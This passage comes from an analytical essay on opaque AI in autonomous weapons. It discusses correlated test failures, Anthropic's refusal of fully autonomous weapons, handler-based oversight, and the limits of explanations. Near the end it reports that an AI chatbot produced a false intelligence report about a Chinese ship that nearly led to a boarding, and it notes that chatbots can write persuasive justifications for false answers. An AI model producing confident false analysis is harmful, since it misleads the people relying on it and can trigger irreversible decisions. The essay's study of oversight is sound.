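The machines make half as many errors as humans on average, so they pass the human comparison standard. But in one of every 100 operations they make 100 wrongful attacks, which could wipe out a village or start a wider war.

Tests can easily miss such a fault. If testers run all 100 machines in each of 30 operations, they may believe they have 3,000 trials. Because the machines fail together, the testers have only 30 independent trials. Completing those without an error supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 10. The faulty machines would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through all 30 operations without an error.

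The example favors the crews, because people who share training and doctrine also share mistakes, such as the Patriot community's excessive trust in its system. Hawley told Scharre only that another person in the same situation would probably assess it differently, and might or might not make the same mistake. Several real crews would therefore sometimes make the same mistake, though probably not all of them at once.

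A defender can also reply that engineers can correct a shared fault in every machine at once, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one. Over 1,000 operations, the crews in the example would make about 2,000 wrongful attacks and the uncorrected machines about 1,000. If engineers fixed the fault after it first appeared, the machines would make 100. This reply is strong for a long war in which no single failure is catastrophic.

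Correcting faults found in use depends on someone noticing them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado ended its shift believing it had destroyed a missile, and people worked out what had happened only after the aircraft failed to return. Weapons operating out of radio contact could repeat an error until they ran out of ammunition. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army quickly restricted how Patriots could engage anti-radiation missiles, but a different fault killed the F/A-18 pilot ten days later. An enemy who discovers a flaw can also wait to exploit it until an important battle.

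Commanders can reduce the risk by releasing fewer machines at a time. If they sent out ten and checked the results before sending more, the shared fault would cause ten wrongful attacks instead of 100 before anyone could intervene. Checking takes time and working communications, which militaries may lack in the situations where they most want autonomy.

"Red herring" is therefore too strong. A military that ignored the difference between 2,000 wrongful attacks and 100 would be accepting avoidable deaths. But Scharre is right that average performance is not enough. Anyone who defends an opaque weapon by its performance also has to show how bad its worst failure could be and who could stop it.

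### From the 2019 compromise to Anthropic's refusal

Despite their differences, Arkin and Scharre joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others in proposing regulations on autonomous weapons in 2019. In *Beyond Deadlock*, the philosopher Maciej Zając (2022) calls the proposal a "minimal compromise solution" from a group that included both proponents and opponents of the weapons. By his account, it aimed to limit their most controversial uses while allowing research on legal compliance and their use in high-end warfare where there are few civilians.

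Zając proposes a longer and stricter list, including a moratorium on weapons that keep learning in combat. Such a weapon may do things that nobody has tested, so its earlier record no longer covers it. He thinks that obeying the law of war would probably require forgoing such learning until there is significant progress in explaining AI decisions in real time. Arkin has a similar worry, and told Scharre that the only ban he "could possibly support" was one on machines that use learning to extend their attacks to new types of target.

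Scharre's concern about removing people has grown more urgent. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre 2024) begins with a Ukrainian company's claim to have fielded a fully autonomous drone. Scharre expects that swarms could speed up battle by reacting faster than people, and could increase the pressure to take humans out of decisions. Removing humans would eliminate the safeguard that his comparison with Aegis depends on. International rules have not kept up with these developments. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), states were due to vote at the end of 2026 on whether to even continue the current UN work on possible elements of regulation.

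Reliability was also central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He added that these weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist, and that without proper oversight they cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops.

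Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and he did not object that the models are opaque. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted the offer. His position therefore leaves open the possibility that better performance and proper oversight could make such weapons acceptable without full explanations.

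The statement carries some weight because Anthropic risked government business by making it. But it contains no error rates or test results, and it concerns the general-purpose models of February 2026. A drone may use a much narrower system to recognise tanks, and its makers would need to test that system separately.

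## Whether predictable behaviour is enough, and the comparison with human judgment

Amodei objected to unreliable models and missing oversight, not to opacity. Wood's 2024 article is the most direct attempt to describe how people could responsibly oversee an opaque weapon. Wood argues that people who take a weapon into battle need to know when it will work and when it will fail, and that they can know this without knowing why.

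### Predicting a weapon without explaining it

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or only simple AI. Some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, classify an object as a threat mainly from its speed and heading. Nobody needs special software to explain these weapons, because people already know the rules they follow.

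Wood thinks opacity can also be harmless in more advanced systems. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed human pilots in several aspects of close air combat. Some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but Wood considers targeting mistakes much less likely in combat between jets. That is true only if someone has already established that the other jet is hostile, which Patriot crews twice failed to do in 2003.

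Wood's argument about opaque weapons that choose targets on the ground depends on whether anyone is monitoring the weapon. If a drone flies beyond radio contact, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Wood argues that explanations given beforehand would not help much either, because the drone's response to a target will depend on details such as the light and the angle of approach. Any list of these factors short enough to use would leave out some that matter.

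This argument works well against explanations of single decisions, but less well against general ones. If the truck-marking system relies on mud, a commander can learn that in one sentence and keep the drones at base on wet days. Wood could answer that engineers should find the fault, and that the commander need only be told to avoid wet ground. But the commander's ability to predict the weapon would then depend on the engineers' explanation.

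### When explanations mislead

Explanations might be more useful to a person who supervises a weapon and can stop it, but Wood worries that a bad explanation could be worse than none. He takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system analysed a photograph of a dog. One heatmap marked the parts of the picture that counted most towards the answer "Siberian husky", and another marked those that counted most towards "transverse flute". The two heatmaps looked almost the same.

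A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's answer, but not how the network used them to reach it. If the heatmap highlighted the back of a truck, a supervisor might assume that the system had detected a gun mount, although a hay rack in the same place could produce the same highlight. Someone who has often seen the system perform well may come to treat the highlight as a justification. A longer explanation might reveal the error, but a supervisor in combat may lack the time to read it or the engineering knowledge to follow it.

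Wood also expects explanations to encourage shortcuts. Officials might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that someone trained on one system can supervise another because both provide explanations.

The heatmaps are good evidence against one kind of explanation, and Wood accepts that designers may eventually produce better ones. His prediction about shortcuts is plausible, but he offers no data for it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) is more open to explanations in the field. He grants that they could help someone who already knows a system well but could also dull that person's intuitions, and he thinks only research on real teams can settle the matter. He has never doubted that explanations are useful to the engineers who design a system or work out why it failed.

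### The dog and its handler

Wood would rely on familiarity with one particular system, as a handler does with a combat assault dog. The handler cannot find out exactly why the dog does something, but can usually predict what it will do, often better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general.

Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. One kind means Buddy knows there is food nearby, and Wood must leash him at once because the food could be poisonous. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with. Wood also responds to some signs he cannot put into words.

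Wood therefore wants each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler. In the 2026 paper, he proposes that handlers join while engineers are still training the AI, so that the handlers can see the data and the mistakes and try to trick the system themselves. The handler then decides whether it is safe to release the system in a given place, and is responsible for the result.

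Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A network can spread one system's fault to many weapons, an enemy can corrupt the training data, and a machine's mistake is more likely than a dog's to point to a wider defect. A handler usually sees a dog bite the wrong person, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not realise its mistake at the time. If handlers do not learn about errors, months of use will make them more confident without making them better at predicting the system.

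Software can also change much faster than a dog. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) note that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the previous version. A handler's intuitions about the old version could then be wrong for the new one.

Wood and Rebera are more cautious than Wood was in 2024. They argue that a commander should by default avoid opaque systems and look first for a person or a deterministic system that can do the job. They allow an exception because they see judgment as a limited resource that stress and fatigue use up. In their example, a commander facing a mobilising enemy can handle the threats so far, but if the enemy opened another front, she could no longer think properly about every critical decision. She might then let an opaque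 system intercept incoming missiles so that she could concentrate on the other decisions.

Even then, she needs at least a minimal understanding of how the system functions and what mistakes it might make. Otherwise she cannot set sensible limits on where, when and against what it operates. Wood and Rebera accept that explainability can help her set these limits. This brings them close to Salmanowitz, who wanted explanations because they could reveal a weapon's limitations.

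Their rule allows a commander to delegate when her judgment is about to fail, which is when she will be worst at checking the system she delegates to. She would have to set the limits earlier, while she was still rested. The rule also conflicts somewhat with Wood's account of handlers, who become familiar with a system through regular use. If commanders used opaque systems only as a last resort, most of that familiarity would have to come from training and exercises.

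### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for an explanation should depend on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. People expect a bank to explain why it refused a loan, but they do not expect a person to explain every decision. An accurate weather forecast needs no explanation, however opaque the system behind it, so a principle that all AI must be explainable demands too much.

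Someone defending opaque weapons could quote that part of the argument, but Robbins concludes that nobody should use machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation. He would allow only older forms of automation there, in which programmers have written out the considerations. If refusing someone a loan requires an explanation, killing someone surely does too. Arkin's coded rules might pass this test, but a learned system that chose whom to attack would not.

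Robbins also argues that explainable AI is redundant, because an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case programmers can code those considerations directly. This argument is less convincing for recognition tasks. A weapon reviewer knows that a gun mount is a good reason to classify a truck as hostile and that mud is a bad one, but that does not mean a programmer can write rules for recognising a gun mount from every angle and in all weathers. The reviewer could therefore use an explanation of a learned system even though nobody could replace that system with written rules.

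### How well people explain themselves

Defenders of opaque weapons often point out that armies already trust people whose minds they cannot inspect. Wood writes that humans are "fundamentally opaque". Kovite, a military lawyer, makes the fullest version of this comparison in *I, Black Box* (2019), using psychological experiments to show that people often give false accounts of their own choices.

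In one experiment, students memorised a list of word pairs. When the researchers later asked for the name of a laundry detergent, students whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". They explained that they liked the box, or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned the word pair.

In another experiment, people chose which of two photographed women they found more attractive. The experimenter then appeared to take away the rejected photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but had sometimes taken away the chosen one instead. People noticed only 25 per cent of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a woman they had not chosen, saying for example that they liked earrings.

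Kovite's third example is a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. The half that handles speech had seen only a chicken's foot. The other half controlled his left hand, which pointed to a snow shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

These results show that a sincere explanation can be false, but not how often soldiers' explanations are. If the word pair doubled the share of students who said "Tide", roughly half of those who said it would probably have done so anyway, and their mothers' shopping may really have been the reason. Kovite also reports that people can often identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and seems plausible to them. A soldier who fires because he has seen a rifle may be able to identify that as the reason.

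Her first military case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 not to pass on a false warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the warning system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and that ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks the feeling probably influenced him more than these reasons did.

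She may be right, though nobody can know. Petrov's reasons were valuable either way, because another officer could have checked them. If the ground radar showed nothing, that was evidence against an attack whether or not it had persuaded Petrov.

Kovite's other two cases ended in deaths. In 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one with a weapon across his back. Their commander authorised an air attack. The people they saw were girls cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite believes this made the soldiers more inclined to see danger.

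In 2015, US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. They had meant to attack a similarly shaped building nearby. Before the attack, a crew member on the aircraft asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground, assuming that they had the right building, replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, "so those nine [personnel] are hostile".

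Kovite argues that a well-designed algorithm would probably have avoided these errors, because it could have given less weight to one frightening week and would have reassessed the target when asked. But she is writing with hindsight. A network trained on many examples of rifles and few of sickles might also have classified the girls as fighters, and reassessing the hospital from the same wrong description could have repeated the error.

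People are opaque too, but Kovite does not treat that as a reason to accept opaque machines. She hopes explainable AI will be easier to correct than people are, because it might describe its own workings more accurately than they can. The husky and flute heatmaps show that this is not guaranteed, but her reasoning makes sense. If people's inability to explain themselves contributed to the deaths in Kunduz, it is odd to cite it as a reason for accepting the same defect in a weapon.

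### Learning from mistakes

In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises two problems with comparing AI to people. First, an AI system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Second, investigators can identify and understand a person's errors, and so learn from them, but they may be unable to find out quickly, or at all, what went wrong with an AI system.

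Kovite's experiments weaken the second point, since a soldier's own account of a mistake may be wrong. But investigators do not have to rely on that account. In the Kunduz case, they can see the faulty reasoning in the exchange between the aircraft and the ground, even if the man who spoke could not have explained it later.

If investigators have the recorded image and the same version of the software, they can remove a detail, such as mud, from the image and run the system again as many times as they like. They cannot send a soldier back to the same moment without his memory of it. These tests would not reveal everything about an opaque system, but they could show which details changed its output. They are possible only if the weapon kept its data, and they usually come after the harm.

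The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that human explanations also matter because people who give reasons for a decision often adjust their later behaviour to fit those reasons. An officer who says he held fire because the radar showed nothing has given himself a reason to check the radar next time, and his colleagues can hold him to it. His explanation can therefore make him more predictable even if it was not quite true when he gave it. Software that describes why a network produced an output does not make the network's later behaviour fit that description.

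People commit themselves to the reasons they state, and current explanation tools do not, though this commitment does not always help. The man on the ground at Kunduz had already said what the target was, and he interpreted the crew's question to fit what he had said.

Wood's writings suggest how he would reply. He could agree with Boothby that investigators need explanations, because he wants troubleshooters to have them. He would probably answer the worry about right answers for wrong reasons by saying that developers must look hard for faults and that handlers should try to break the system before it goes to war. That helps, but they will find only the faults they happen to test for. He could answer Peters by giving the commitment to the handler, who can promise not to release the system in dust and can take the blame for breaking that promise. Wood doubts that an AI could be sincere,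 so he does not need the machine to keep promises.

Boothby and Wood disagree more about who has to judge the weapon. Boothby thinks states will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and would then need to set a required level for each use. He suggests that a decision whether to use a nuclear weapon may require absolute confidence. Commanders who respect the limits set by the weapon review may then assume that the systems they receive are lawful. Wood and Rebera would still have a commander refuse a system she does not understand well enough. Their rule offers more protection when the battlefield differs from the conditions the reviewer considered.

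### The report about the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in a CNN story of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

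According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. US forces prepared to board the ship, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air and that one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

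It is less clear how the mistake happened. Keating says CNN's story does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the error. Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, writes that the chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts, that the analyst used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and that officials stopped the operation after someone examined the report more closely. Those details may be right, but they come from a personal newsletter retelling CNN's story.

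An explanation that pointed to the line in the manifest behind the nuclear conclusion might have helped, because a specialist could have checked that line. But a chatbot can write a fluent justification for a false answer, and a persuasive one could have made the report harder to doubt. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning may be no more accurate than the students' accounts of why they said "Tide".

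The analyst's superiors could have learned from testing how much weight to give such a finding. Very few ships carry nuclear components, so even an accurate tool could raise more false alarms than true ones, as the truck-marking system would on a road with hardly any hostile vehicles. But analysts can ask a general chatbot almost anything, so testers cannot measure its error rate for every question in advance.

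A source check looks like the best safeguard in this case. To test whether the ship was carrying nuclear components, an analyst could compare the claim with the original manifest and ask a weapons specialist about the items on it, without knowing how the chatbot works or why it made the claim. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

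Keating also describes the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system was the likely cause. An accurate explanation of how Maven processed the data might not have revealed that the data was old, but checking its date could have.

Officials had time to correct the report about the ship because a boarding takes planning and they could call it off at the last minute. A drone crew with a minute to decide whether to strike a truck may have no second source to consult, and they cannot undo a strike.
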